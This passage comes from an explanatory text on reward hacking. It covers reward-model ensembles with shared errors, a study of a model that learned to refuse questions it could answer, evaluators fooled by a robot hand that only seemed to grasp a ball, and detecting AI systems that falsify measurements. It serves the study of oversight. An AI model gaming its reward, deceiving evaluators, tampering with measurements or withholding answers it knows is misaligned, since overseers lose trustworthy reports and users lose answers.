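The average is higher for the second response than for the first, but the two cautious scores are not. In the experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human judgment. With the cautious scores, quality didn't decline even when the language model chose from 12,500 responses and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Reinforcement learning with these scores also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

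Variance among the reward models' scores can itself serve as a warning. When Coste and colleagues trained on the average score with noisy labels, this variance rose about 2.5-fold, compared with only about 20% when they used the variance penalty.

### Errors that every reward model shares

None of the three scores detects the shared error in the last row. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in models trained on human preferences. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and included fewer numbers. The ensemble members had all learned to reward these features, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors.

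Ensembles still helped, especially if their members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the chosen output beat the original model's 90% of the time when the pretraining seeds differed, compared with 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed and 85.3% with a single reward model. Coste and colleagues' more favorable results may be partly due to their setup, in which the larger reward model both labeled the training pairs and graded the results, so any bias it shared with the five smaller models would not count as an error.

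Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Write judge $j$'s score for a response as its true quality plus an error, $r_j = q + e_j$. For any quantity $h$ that varies between responses,

$$r_j = (q+h) + (e_j-h).$$

So the scores would be the same if the response were better by $h$ and every judge underrated it by $h$ more. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish these cases, just as only outside knowledge can show whether "cow" means the animal or the ground.

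Adding judges helps little if their errors are similar. If all errors have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, then $J$ judges are worth

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, five judges are worth about 1.5 and a hundred are worth about 1.7. Afrin and Shihab also show that, under assumptions about the error distribution, the amount by which the ensemble can overrate the best of $K$ responses grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$, apart from a constant. Going from 100 responses to 10,000 raises that part of the bound by 41%.

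*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that when the members of an ensemble share a bias, training on the ensemble leads to the behavior that scores highest on their biased average. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average of four different language models' judgments of answers to math problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

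An agent can also turn the judges' shared errors into a broader rule. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer that a judge, another language model, accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that one model, Llama, answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known, but it still named nearly all present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had said it didn't know.

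The rejections fit both "abstain on these particular questions" and "abstain on former states", and Llama learned something close to the second rule. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a less strict version of the reward and changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. The refusal rate was 5% when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on it refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals didn't reveal the problem, so developers would have to test different kinds of question separately.

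### What human feedback leaves open

Human judges can also make systematic mistakes, because their feedback depends on what they think the agent did. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to have grasped a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what evaluators believe happened. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good.

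Their model describes each course of events by a list of features. An evaluator assigns a value to each feature, and rates a video by adding up the values of the features they believe it shows. Suppose that an evaluator sees only CoinRun videos in which they believe that the agent got the coin and reached the end of the level, or did neither. If they rate the first kind 10 and the second 0, then

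$$R_{\text{coin}}+R_{\text{end}}=10.$$

Values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all fit the ratings, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't rule any of them out. A single video in which the evaluator believes that the agent got the coin without reaching the end would determine both values. The video wouldn't help if the agent got the coin without reaching the end but the evaluator thought it had reached the end.

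In general, let $E$ be the matrix that turns feature values into ratings through the evaluator's beliefs, and $\Lambda$ the matrix that turns them into the true worth of each course of events. Two sets of values, $R$ and $R'$, remain indistinguishable but matter for behavior if

$$E(R-R')=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda(R-R')\neq 0.$$

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no such pair exists. One way to achieve this is to show evaluators enough videos that their beliefs linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

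The exact version requires developers to know which features the evaluator uses and what the evaluator believes about every video. Lang and Forré therefore also allow a broader model that can represent everything the true model can, and suggest building it from the internal features of a large pretrained model. The work is theoretical, so it is still unclear whether this is practical.

### Falsified measurements

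An AI system might also deceive its evaluators by falsifying the measurements they rely on. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on two data sets designed for detecting this. The trusted examples have accurate measurements, so their labels fit both "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good". In the untrusted examples, a system may have falsified the measurements to hide a bad outcome, and ACE has to distinguish real successes from fake ones.

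Nobody has to choose between the heads in this case, because falsification makes bad outcomes look good and never the reverse. When the heads disagree, the intended head is the one that predicts a bad outcome. ACE was therefore trained to produce disagreements only in that direction, with an assumed minimum rate of 10%, close to the actual share of fake successes.

ACE beat the baselines and DivDis on both data sets without using any of the untrusted measurements. An existing method, a probe that looks for evidence of tampering, did better, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961, though ACE came within one percentage point of it on the first data set. Unlike ACE, the existing methods can use the several measurements in each example, which may contradict one another if tampering partly fails. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful when a system leaves no such traces.

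The test used a fixed set of examples. If developers rewarded a system for passing the detector, training would favor falsifications that both heads accept as real successes. The developers would then need new examples from that system and an independent way to check its outcomes.
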